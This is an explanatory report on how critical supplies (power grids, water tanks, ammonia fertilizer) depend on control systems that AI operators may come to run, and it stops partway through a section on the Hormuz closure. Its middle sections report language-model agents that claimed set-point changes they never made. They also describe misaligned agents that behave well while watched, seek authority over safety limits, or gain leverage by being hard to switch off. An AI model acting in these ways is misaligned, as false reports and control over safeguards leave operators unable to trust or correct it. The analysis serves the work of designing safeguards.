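# Human dependence on fertilizer, water, refrigeration and transport systems that autonomous AI may come to operate

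## Which supplies keep people alive and who controls them

Most people depend for survival on industrial supplies they could not replace themselves, including electricity, nitrogen fertilizer, treated water, refrigeration and transport. Electricity lights and heats homes, runs appliances, and drives much of the machinery behind the other four. Without nitrogen fertilizer, the same fields would yield far less food. Water treatment makes water safe to drink, and sewage works remove waste that would otherwise spread disease. Refrigeration keeps meat, milk, vaccines and insulin usable between the producer and the user. Transport brings food, fuel, medicines and spare parts to places that do not make them. Each is a dependency, meaning something that people or another industry cannot do without for long.

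People see the tap and the shop but not much of what supplies them, including the schedule for pumping water into the tower overnight, the plant that makes the ammonia for most nitrogen fertilizer, and the dispatch software that sets which power stations run and how hard. When a utility hands its pump schedule from an engineer to a computer program, nothing changes at the tap, so customers have no reason to ask who or what now controls it. AI systems have begun to take over some of these decisions.

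### How a control system fills a tank

A control system is the set of sensors, computers and actuators that keep a plant or network running at chosen values. Engineers also call it operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how these systems usually work. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor adjusts the process.

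In a town's water tank, a sensor measures the depth of the water. A controller, which is a small rugged computer near the pump, reads the sensor and starts or stops the pump's motor. The set-point is the value the controller is programmed to maintain. If the set-point is four metres, the pump runs while the water is below that depth and stops when the water reaches it. Such loops of measuring and adjusting repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, often too fast for a person to take part.

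Supervisory software sits above the controller. It collects readings from many tanks and pumps (every five seconds or every minute in NIST's examples), shows them on screens in a control room and sends new set-points to the controllers. It might raise the tank's set-point at night, when electricity is cheap. A human operator watches the screens, answers alarms and can overrule the software. NIST recommends that plants be able to fall back in stages from full automation to manual operation.

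An independent trip is a separate protective device that shuts equipment down at a fixed limit, regardless of commands from the main control system. On the tank, it would be a second sensor near the rim with its own connection to the pump's power switch. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants have elaborate versions called safety instrumented systems. According to NIST, these were historically physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some modern designs let the two communicate or put both in one device.

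Two accidents three days apart in December 2005 show why this last layer matters. At Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, petrol was flowing into a storage tank when the gauge stuck, shortly after three in the morning. *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the UK regulator for major industrial hazards, explains that nobody noticed because staff were used to waiting for an alarm before they acted, and all three of the control room's alarms for a rising level relied on the stuck gauge. The three alarms therefore amounted to a single layer of protection. An independent switch higher up should have closed the valves, but it failed because the installers had left off a part whose purpose they misunderstood. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people, though nobody died.

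The other accident emptied the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk in Missouri, where a utility pumps water up a mountain and later lets it run down through turbines to make electricity. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, traced the cause for the federal energy regulator. The pipes that held the level sensors had worked loose, which lifted the sensors and made the water seem lower than it was. Staff noticed the movement in October and set the pumps to stop two feet lower, but the error kept growing. On the morning of 14 December the screens showed the water at an elevation of 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic stop at 1,594. The water had actually passed 1,597 feet and was running over the lowest part of the wall. The embankment gave way and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

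Two backup probes near the rim should have stopped the pumps whatever the other sensors showed. In November 2004 the utility had placed them at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, lower than any part of the wall. By the time of the breach they hung a few inches below the rim, but the wall had settled unevenly, so both were above its lowest point. A change to the program also meant that both probes, instead of either one, had to be wet for a full minute before the pumps would stop. Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why anyone had raised the probes, though the writer of one internal email recalled a wish to avoid false trips from ordinary waves. One pump needed about 15 minutes to raise the water by a foot, so at their original heights the probes would have stopped it more than ten minutes before water first went over the wall.

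Staff at Taum Sauk changed both the set-point and the height of the probes. Lowering the set-point slightly increased the safety margin, and anyone could have reversed it. Raising the probes disabled the only device that would have caught the error in the readings. The difference between adjusting a setting and disabling a safeguard also matters a great deal when an AI system makes the changes.

### Where an AI operator fits in

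An AI operator is an AI system that makes or carries out decisions about control, dispatch, purchasing or maintenance for a plant or network. Its authority is what it may do without a person's approval, which can range from giving advice to moving equipment directly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) shows where an AI operator might be placed, using a standard hierarchy of levels called the Purdue model. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. The table applies the Purdue levels to the water tank.

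| Level | In the tank example | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Depth gauge, pump motor | Readings serve as training data |
| 1: local controllers | The computer that starts and stops the pump | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for the pumping station | Early warning of equipment faults |
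| 3: site-wide supervision | Operating records, maintenance plans | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5: business networks | Budgets, purchasing | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes |

Plants typically use predictive models at the lower levels and language models at the business levels at the top, away from the equipment. CISA also separates passive AI, whose recommendations go through the plant's normal approval process, from active AI, which directly influences control. It warns that with active AI, problems can escalate before operators are aware of them. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

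Engineers who build such agents disagree about how much authority the agents should eventually have. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) specifies that the language model never has authority to execute anything. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) treats the advisory role as a possible first stage, before plants trust agents to control equipment themselves. Practice has moved quickly since 2024, when Crichton, Ji and colleagues reviewed reported uses of AI in infrastructure for *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* and found no explicit example of generative AI, the kind that includes language models, in operational technology.

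In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change set-points on a real air-drying system in South Korea that several research groups use every day. Every command had to pass through software that the agents could not alter. It checked whether the run allowed changes to that set-point, whether the new value was in the permitted range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last one. Over 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands and the software refused 25. Of those, 15 named a set-point that was off limits, nine exceeded the cap on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had deliberately withheld the limits from the agents, so many of the refusals came from agents discovering what the limits were. The agents still brought the humidity or temperature into the target band in 12 runs.

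If an agent can adjust a set-point only within a range that people chose beforehand, the worst it can do through that set-point is hold the plant at a bad value within the range. Engineers can work out what that would do to the equipment without knowing how the model reasons. If the agent could also edit the range, the list of permitted set-points or the trip limit, engineers would lose that assurance, and the worst case would depend on the agent's judgment.

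A system that checks commands still needs an independent trip. The automatic stops at Taum Sauk were set to reasonable values, and software of the kind Joo and Kim used would probably have accepted them, but the water level measurement was wrong. A trip with its own sensor measures the water separately, so it can catch an error that began before anyone gave a command.

Operators also tend to want safety limits moved when the limits interfere with their work. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model wrote set-points every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, and a rule-based check admitted or blocked each one. Of the check's 590 interventions, 534 arose because the column's normal operating target lay right on a safety limit, so the check obstructed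 good operation as well as bad. On a real plant, this would give the staff, or an AI operator with orders to raise output, a standing reason to move the limit. The worry about false trips at Taum Sauk was a similar reason.

The simulation also suggests a reason to leave the fast, low-level control loops as they are. Without the check, the model did better than a conventional controller at moving the column to some new targets, but its accumulated error was about ten times the controller's when countering a disturbance.

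### Mistakes, attacks and goals of the AI's own

Suppose the town's water tank runs dry and AI played a part. An outsider may have used AI to break into the control system and stop the pump. An authorized AI operator may have misjudged the demand for water and stopped the pump too soon. Or the AI operator may have stopped it on purpose because an empty tank served a goal of its own.

Discussions of AI and infrastructure often fail to separate these cases. Crichton and colleagues divide the risk into malicious use of AI against infrastructure and failures of AI inside it, which puts the second and third cases in one category. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates them. The paper, which is about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural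 risks. The first three correspond to the outsider, the AI operator with its own goal and the AI operator in error.

Attacks by outsiders are an old cybersecurity problem. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of the ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, to shut its lines and pay $4.4 million. Such attacks don't require an AI operator, and defending against them largely means keeping intruders out. They fall outside the present subject even when the intruder uses the plant's own AI to do the damage, because the purpose is still the intruder's. For instance, someone might hide instructions in text that the AI reads, a danger that *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* points out.

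The subject here is the other two cases, in which the owners have given the AI operator its access. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the control room. In at least four of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent reported set-point changes that it had not made. One agent reported five changes over more than three hours in which it sent no commands. It noticed twice that the set-point had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant for the discrepancy. The experiment gives no sign of a hidden aim, but a human operator who relied on these reports would have been misled as badly as if the agent had lied.

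A misaligned agent is an AI system that plans and acts toward goals its developers and users did not intend. Unlike a mistake, its harmful actions can take safeguards into account. For example, it might behave well during testing or seek authority over the safety limits. An automatic shutdown that the agent cannot reach protects the tank from both mistakes and misaligned agents. A long record of good behaviour is decent evidence that a system does not make frequent mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it is not a misaligned agent with a reason to wait.

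When a supply stops, the harm depends on its buffer and its restoration time. The buffer is how long stocks, storage or slow physical change protect people after the supply stops. The restoration time is how long it takes to bring the supply back or replace it by other means. If a town's tank holds a day's water and its pump takes three days to repair, the town goes two days without water. Most people will not notice the failure if a spare pump can be running within hours. Buffers range from seconds on an electricity grid to months for stored grain.

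Fragility is the degree to which an error or fault in controlling a supply leads to lasting harm, even if no one intends it. Leverage is the bargaining power an operator gets from being able to withhold a supply, or from being too disruptive to remove. One can be high while the other is low. If one bad command from an AI operator could ruin a town's only pump, the water supply is fragile, but the AI has little leverage if staff can disconnect it in a minute and run the pump manually. An AI that has run the network without fault for ten years may have more leverage. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Once they have lost it, switching off the AI could itself interrupt the water supply.

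## Electricity and gas, and how their failures spread

A town's water tank gives staff hours to deal with a stopped pump, but an electricity grid has almost no such buffer. Its lines and transformers store very little energy, so power stations must generate as much as customers use every second. When supply and demand differ too much, equipment starts disconnecting automatically, and a whole country can lose power in less than a minute.

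### How a grid stays in balance

Generators driven by steam, gas or water produce alternating current, and all those on a connected network spin in step. The frequency is the number of cycles the current completes each second, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning generators. They slow down, and the frequency falls across the network. Too much supply raises it, so operators can tell from the frequency whether supply matches demand across the entire grid.

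The momentum of the machines slows the fall for a few seconds, which gives other responses time to act. The table shows the main ones in Texas in 2021, according to the official inquiry into that winter's blackouts, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The report is by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

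| Response | Who or what decides | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Generators open their fuel or steam valves further | Automatic, at each machine | Within seconds |
| Central software adjusts the output of several power stations | Automatic | Continuously |
| Customers enrolled as reserves drop off | Automatic, or on operators' orders | At 59.7 Hz, or when ordered |
| Other customers cut demand by agreement | Operators | Within 10 or 30 minutes of a request |
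| Rotating blackouts | Operators | When reserves run too low |
| Relays cut off blocks of customers | Automatic | From 59.3 Hz |
| Generators disconnect to protect themselves | Automatic | After nine minutes below 59.4 Hz |

A generator can only help if it has spare capacity. A 500-megawatt (MW) unit that is already producing 475 MW can add only 25 MW. Texas therefore requires at least 2,300 MW of reserves, enough to cover the sudden loss of a nuclear unit and the next-largest unit together. If reserves run out, the only option left is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Operators do this by hand when the frequency is falling slowly, and relays do it when the frequency is falling too fast for people to respond.

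Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, needs separate control because it varies from place to place. It depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment can raise the local voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltages tend to rise on a lightly loaded network. Conventional power stations can absorb the excess, as can coils called shunt reactors, which operators connect when needed.

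Restarting a grid after a total blackout is harder than keeping one running, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. A few stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside power. Operators use one of these to energise a line, then connect a little demand, bring in another station and keep the small network balanced as it grows. They build several of these networks and then join them. Relays still protect the equipment, but people decide the order of the steps.

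### Loops between electricity, gas and telecoms

Gas-fired power stations stop without gas, and many gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors stop without electricity. The grid and telecoms also depend on each other. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), control systems at power stations and substations receive commands over communication networks, whose routers and cell towers run on grid power. Some of the backup generators for this equipment burn gas. The data centres that run AI systems also need grid power.

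*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts links between infrastructures into four types, and a course at Penn State World Campus reproduces its definitions. A physical link carries a material product, such as gas for a power station. A cyber link carries information, such as a command to a substation. Infrastructures have a geographic link if one local event can damage them all, as when a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge. A logical link works through some other mechanism, often human decisions, as when cheap petrol brings more holidaymakers onto the roads.

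These types need different remedies. A spare fuel tank protects a power station from a break in a physical link, but it does not protect the cable under the bridge. With a geographic link, one event can make many sites fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Logical links are the easiest to miss, since they may exist only in a contract or a list of priority customers, both of which mattered in Texas.

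### Texas, February 2021

An arctic front reached Texas in the second week of February 2021. By the night of the 14th, power stations were failing faster than ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, could replace their output. Its reserves fell below the 2,300 MW minimum at 12:09 a.m. on the 15th. At 1:20 ERCOT ordered local utilities to cut off 1,000 MW of demand, and by 1:50 the total ordered had reached 5,000 MW.

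A minute later the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz, which started nine-minute timers on relays protecting about 17,000 MW of generation. FERC and NERC concluded that the whole Texas grid could have gone dark if those generators had disconnected. The frequency fell as low as 59.304 Hz. ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW of cuts at 1:55, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds, about halfway through the countdown. Cuts reached 10,500 MW by 2:00 and peaked at 20,000 MW that evening.

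The margin was thin because the grid's automatic responses had already been used up. At 1:18, the loss of a single 133 MW unit on a 64,000 MW system visibly lowered the frequency of the whole grid, because most other generators were already running at full output. Operators saved the grid by making several large cuts to customers' power within minutes of one another.

Cold was the shared cause. Freezing caused 44.2% of the outages, reductions and failed starts at power stations across Texas and neighbouring states, and fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused 31.4%. Of the freezing failures, 81% happened at temperatures within the units' stated design limits. Some began with a bad measurement, as at Taum Sauk. At one coal unit, a frozen sensor line gave a falsely high reading of the water in the boiler, and the unit shut down while it was producing 577 MW. A precautionary shutdown protects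 the boiler, but on a night like that it also removes power the grid badly needs.

Gas production in Texas fell by as much as 70% from its January average, partly because gas production and power generation depend on each other. Most of the gas sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers, so when utilities cut demand to save the grid, they could also cut power to sites that supplied gas to power plants. ERCOT had not foreseen this because it orders the cuts but lets the utilities choose which circuits to cut.

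Deliberate power cuts (load shedding) made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel trouble, 60% had already failed or cut their output before load shedding began. Across the event, freezing and bad weather caused 58% of the decline in gas production, while loss of power caused somewhat more than a fifth (the inquiry gives both 21.5% and 23.5%). The storm also brought down power lines, and the inquiry could not separate those outages from load shedding.

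Contracts added a logical link. A firm contract entitles the buyer to delivery even when gas is scarce. Only 29% of the gas-fired units with fuel-related outages had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. Many pipeline operators reported meeting all their firm commitments, so an operator could fulfil its contracts while a power station on its pipeline went without fuel.

The blackouts were supposed to rotate, with each neighbourhood losing power for a short time. But utilities had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, and keep at least 25% of demand connected to the automatic relays in case the frequency fell again. With cuts this deep, they had few other circuits to rotate. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages. The causes of death included hypothermia,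 carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions made worse by the cold. Burst pipes and unpowered pumps lowered water pressure, and over 14 million people were told to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut electricity to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Unlike operators in Texas, those in Spain had neither minutes to act nor a tool that suited the problem. The Spanish blackout began with too much voltage instead of too little power. It was the first of its kind in Europe, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The panel of 49 experts found no single root cause.

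Late that morning, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European network. The Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations using an agreed procedure, but this reduced the current in Spanish lines, which raised their voltage. Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff did not have time to connect the rest by hand, as the equipment required.

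Other equipment did little to hold the voltage down. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when they cut their output. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required, without penalty. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, which left little room before generators disconnected to prevent damage. Portugal's limit was 420.

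At 12:32:57, plants near Granada producing 355 MW tripped. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz, and 928 MW more followed within a second across five provinces. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. The power lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21. The whole Iberian system collapsed three seconds later, 27 seconds after the trip near Granada (ENTSO-E, 2025).

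Automatic load shedding started as the frequency fell, but ENTSO-E's panel concluded that it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers saved the Texas grid by restoring the balance between supply and demand, but it also raises the voltage, because it reduces the current on the lines and disconnects equipment that was absorbing reactive power.

The collapse also shows that independent trips can cause failures. A working trip would have prevented the disasters at Buncefield and Taum Sauk. In Spain, trips protected generators from damage, but together they brought down the grid. The panel found that many protection settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the system. A trip at one plant responds only to conditions at that plant, so engineers have to set the limits on thousands of machines with the whole network in mind.

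The blackout cut off all electricity demand in Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW), according to the trade publication Digital Substation, which cited the panel's full report. Trains and metros stopped, card terminals failed, and blocks of flats that relied on electric pumps lost running water.

Operators began the recovery by re-energising a line from France by 12:44 and the link to Morocco at 13:04. Hydroelectric plants in Spain started without outside power, and by 15:30 eight separate islands of the grid were running, according to Power Peak Digest, though some early attempts had failed. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, Modern Power Systems reported, and a line from Spain helped from 18:36. Portugal's transmission network was back at 00:22, about 12 hours after the collapse. In Spain every substation on the transmission grid had power by 04:00,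 and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. Both countries could draw on a neighbour whose grid still had power, which would not be possible if grids failed across most of the world.

People in the control room can only prepare for a collapse that takes half a minute and repair the damage afterwards. Faster automatic voltage control would have helped in the April 2025 blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the remedies, none of which requires AI, as technology that operators can already deploy.

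### Estimating how far a failure spreads

Planners use models to estimate how much damage a failure in one sector will do to others. The simplest widely used one is the inoperability input-output model. Lecture notes from Politecnico di Milano (2025) trace it to a 2001 paper by Haimes and Jiang and, before that, to Wassily Leontief's work on how industries buy from one another. It has one equation:

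q = Aq + c

Each entry in q is the share of a sector's normal output that is missing, from 0 (working fully) to 1 (stopped). Each entry in c is the loss that the original event causes directly. Each number in the table A is the share of output one sector would lose if another stopped completely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm directly knocks out 10% of a region's electricity. The power sector would lose 40% of its output if gas stopped, and the gas sector would lose half of its output if power stopped:

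q_power = 0.4 q_gas + 0.1

q_gas = 0.5 q_power

The 10% loss of power reduces gas supply by 5%. That reduces power supply by another 2%, which reduces gas supply by another 1%, and so on in shrinking rounds. Substituting the second equation into the first gives q_power = 0.2 q_power + 0.1, so power falls by 12.5% in total and gas by 6.25%. If water supply follows q_water = 0.8 q_power, it falls by 10%, even though the storm didn't damage any pumps.

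The loop multiplies the original loss by 1/(1 − p), where p is the product of the two coefficients. Here p is 0.2, so the multiplier is 1.25. If both coefficients were 0.9, the multiplier would exceed five, and the same storm would cut the region's electricity by more than half.

The model is useful for finding loops and comparing their strength, but it leaves out stocks and thresholds. Stocks delay the damage, so a water company with a full tank loses nothing for the first few hours, however large its coefficient. Thresholds can make a small extra loss catastrophic, whereas in the model doubling the shock always doubles the harm. The Texas grid, for example, was less than five minutes from losing another 17,000 MW, which a linear equation would not show.

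People's decisions also affect how strongly one system depends on another. In Texas, gas supply depended on electricity partly because of which circuits utilities chose to cut, so adding gas sites to the list of protected customers would have reduced that dependence without any new equipment. Such decisions take little effort to get right, but planners and AI operators can easily overlook them.

Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, describe a version that includes recovery over time. Each sector has a repair rate, such as about a third of the remaining damage per day for one that typically recovers in two weeks. They also let the coefficients change with the severity of the outage. For example, a minor power cut barely affects a telephone network with backup power, but a complete blackout may stop it. These additions require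 many more numbers, and data on past failures are scarce.

### Whether coupled networks are more fragile

The best-known theoretical result about linked infrastructures is more alarming. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each network is a set of points joined by random links, and each point depends on one partner in the other network. After some points fail, each remaining point keeps working only if it and its partner both belong to the largest connected cluster in their own networks. Failures in one network break up the other, which causes further failures in the first, and this repeats until no more points fail.

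Let p be the fraction of points that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per point, and P the fraction still working at the end. For one network on its own,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

and for two coupled networks with the same k, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a point is still attached to the main cluster. It is squared for the coupled pair because a point must be attached in both networks.

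With four links per point, a single network has a working core that shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its points have failed. A coupled pair of such networks collapses abruptly when about 39% have failed. Just before that threshold, 31% of the points still work, and just past it almost none do. Hubs, the highly connected points, help a single network survive random failures, but they are much less useful in a coupled pair because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off.

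Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, argue that real grids do not behave like this abstract model. If they did, every new communication link would be a liability, and operators would get little warning of a collapse. In the model, failures spread between linked points. When a line fails on a real grid, its current shifts to parallel routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. The model also includes communication failures that disable power stations, but not the commands that can prevent overloads.

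Korkali and colleagues tested how communication links affect the spread of grid failures, using a 2,383-point model of the Polish grid and a communication network of similar shape. They knocked out 5% of the points at random and varied how many grid points had a communication link. In one version, batteries kept the communication network running through power cuts. In another, communication points could fail when the local power did. In both, more links made the grid more robust, because the control centre could detect overloads and stop them spreading by reducing supply or demand. More links did harm only in a third version, in which generators and customers disconnected as soon as their communication point failed. That version is very different from how engineers design such systems.

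The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Coupling is dangerous if losing the control link also stops the equipment, but helpful if the equipment can keep running without it. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), reaches much the same view, but notes that control-system failures have often been crucial in real blackouts and that researchers lack the data to build realistic models of linked networks. Korkali and colleagues also assumed in their experiment that the control centre always chose the best available action, so their results show the value of good commands arriving on time, but not what would happen if the control centre, or an AI operator working there, sent bad ones.

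## Nitrogen fertilizer and the food that depends on it

The blackouts in Texas and Iberia affected customers within seconds or hours, but an ammonia plant can stand idle for weeks before anyone eats less, because fertilizer stocks, the growing season and grain stores delay the effect. This gives people time to find other supplies, but it also hides the damage, because a nitrogen shortage in spring may not show in harvest figures until autumn, when it is too late to correct.

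### From natural gas to grain

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and a lack of it often limits how much a field can grow. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but in a form (N2) that most plants cannot use. Peas, beans and other legumes have bacteria in their roots that convert it into a form they can use. For other crops, farmers relied on manure, crop rotation and the nitrogen already in the soil until the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way in 1908 to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia (NH3). Carl Bosch developed the process for industry, and the Haber-Bosch process is still the main source of synthetic nitrogen fertilizer.

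Most ammonia plants get their hydrogen from natural gas, though many in China use coal. The table describes a gas-based plant that also makes urea, the most widely used solid nitrogen fertilizer.

| Step | What happens | What the control system holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | The plant strips sulfur from the gas, because sulfur ruins catalysts | Gas temperature and flow |
| Reforming | CH4 + H2O → CO + 3H2, over nickel at about 800°C; added air brings in the nitrogen | Ratio of steam to gas, furnace temperature |
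| Shift and purification | CO + H2O → CO2 + H2; a solvent then absorbs the carbon dioxide | Catalyst temperature, solvent flow |
| Synthesis | N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3, over iron at 400–500°C and 100–250 times atmospheric pressure | Three parts hydrogen to one of nitrogen, temperature, pressure |
| Urea | 2NH3 + CO2 → CO(NH2)2 + H2O, in two stages | Ratio of ammonia to carbon dioxide, temperature, pressure |

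The conditions for synthesis are a compromise between yield and speed. Four molecules become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives off heat, so a cooler reactor would eventually convert more of the gas, but it would take far too long. Even with the iron catalyst, only about a fifth of the gas reacts on each pass. The plant chills the mixture until the ammonia turns liquid, drains it off and returns the remaining gas to the reactor.

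Each step depends on the others. For example, waste heat from reforming makes the steam that drives the compressors, so a disturbance in the furnace soon reaches the synthesis reactor. The control system continuously corrects small disturbances. Separate safety systems, called trips, shut down part or all of the plant if it loses gas, steam or power, if a boiler runs low on water, or if a compressor vibrates too much.

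A plant that trips and stays hot may be running again in a day or two. A cold start usually takes several days, because operators must heat the reformer slowly to avoid cracking its tubes and brick lining, and then bring each catalyst up to temperature in turn. If the trip failed and a large reactor or compressor broke, repairs could take months.

An ammonia plant, unlike the power stations in Texas, can usually shut down automatically without hurting anyone who depends on it, because its products can be stored. A refrigerated tank of 30,000 tonnes holds 15 days' output from a plant making 2,000 tonnes a day, and urea keeps for months in a dry warehouse. Designers can therefore set the plant's automatic shutdowns cautiously, though this loses some production.

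The buffer shrinks as the season for spreading fertilizer approaches. Maize takes up most of its nitrogen over a few weeks of fast growth in early summer, and winter wheat does so in spring. Fertilizer that arrives later does little for the yield. A month's delay in April could leave an Iowa maize crop short of nitrogen, while the same delay in August may do no harm. Torero Cullen, chief economist of the United Nations food agency FAO, points out in *The Clock Is Ticking* that planting goes ahead regardless of wars and blockades.

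### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

Estimates tend to put the share of the world's population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizer between 40% and 50%, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017). Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who studies energy and food, put it at about 40% in 2002. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) puts it at 48%. Rosa and Gabrielli estimated in 2023 that synthetic nitrogen feeds about 3.8 billion people, also a little under half.

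Smil calculated his figure by multiplying two shares. Synthetic fertilizer supplied a little over half of the nitrogen that crops received. Crops, eaten directly or fed to animals, supplied about three quarters of the protein in human diets, and fish and grazing animals supplied the rest of the protein. Multiplying the two shares gives about 40%.

Stewart and colleagues (2005) compared yields with and without fertilizer in long-running field experiments and attributed at least 30–50% of the crop to commercial fertilizer, counting phosphorus and potassium as well as nitrogen. Erisman and colleagues calculated that a hectare of farmland supported 4.3 people in 2008, up from 1.9 in 1908. Better seeds, irrigation and machinery contributed to that rise, and their effects are hard to separate from that of nitrogen, according to Our World in Data.

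These estimates give a rough sense of what one plant is worth. Ammonia is 82% nitrogen by weight. A large plant that makes 2,000 tonnes a day and runs for 330 days a year therefore produces

2,000 × 0.82 × 330 ≈ 541,000 tonnes of nitrogen.

Farmers worldwide apply roughly 110 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year. If that feeds 3.8 billion people, each tonne feeds about 35, and the plant's output feeds about 19 million, roughly the population of Romania.

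The plant makes only about 0.5% of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, and other plants could make up some of the loss if it closed, so 19 million people would not necessarily starve. Even if every plant stopped, half of humanity would not starve at once. The estimates describe how much of today's food contains synthetic nitrogen, and the food system uses nitrogen wastefully. The world applies about 29 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen a year for each person it feeds, while someone who eats 80 grams of protein a day takes in less than five kilograms of nitrogen a year. Much of the difference washes into rivers, escapes into the air or goes into food that people throw away.

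Changes in diet could also reduce some of the need for synthetic nitrogen. More than a third of the world's cereals are fed to animals, which return only part of the protein they eat, and people could eat more of that grain themselves. Our World in Data notes that rich countries use a large share of their crops to produce meat and bioenergy, so the proportion of people who need synthetic nitrogen for their basic diet may be lower than 48% in those countries and higher in poor ones.

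Soil also holds nitrogen of its own. At Rothamsted, a research station in England, wheat plots that have had no fertilizer or manure since the 1840s still yield about a tonne per hectare, far below a modern harvest. A field that usually gets plenty of fertilizer has more nitrogen left over for its first season without any than these plots do. A worldwide loss of industry would cut yields much further than losing fertilizer alone, because farms would also lose fuel and pesticides.

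A smaller shortage can do very different amounts of harm depending on who goes without. The first kilograms of fertilizer on a field raise the yield much more than the last ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that N kilograms of nitrogen per hectare give a yield in tonnes of

Y = 2 + 0.04N − 0.0001N²

When a well-supplied farmer cuts fertilizer from 180 kilograms to 150, the harvest falls by 0.21 tonnes of grain, less than 4%. The same 30-kilogram cut by a farmer who has only 40 kilograms reduces the harvest by 1.05 tonnes, which is five times as much and almost a third of the crop.

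The consultancy Oxford Economics drew a similar distinction in 2026, according to Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming*. It estimated that farmers in rich countries, and in heavily subsidized markets such as India, could use 10–15% less fertilizer with limited effect on yields, but that even small cuts in poorer economies risked much larger losses. Markets tend to make this worse, because farmers who could manage with less fertilizer can often outbid those in poorer economies.

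### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The countries around the Persian Gulf have cheap natural gas and export much of it as ammonia and urea, mostly through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait effectively closed after war broke out in Iran on 28 February 2026, putting about a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer trade at risk, according to Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*.

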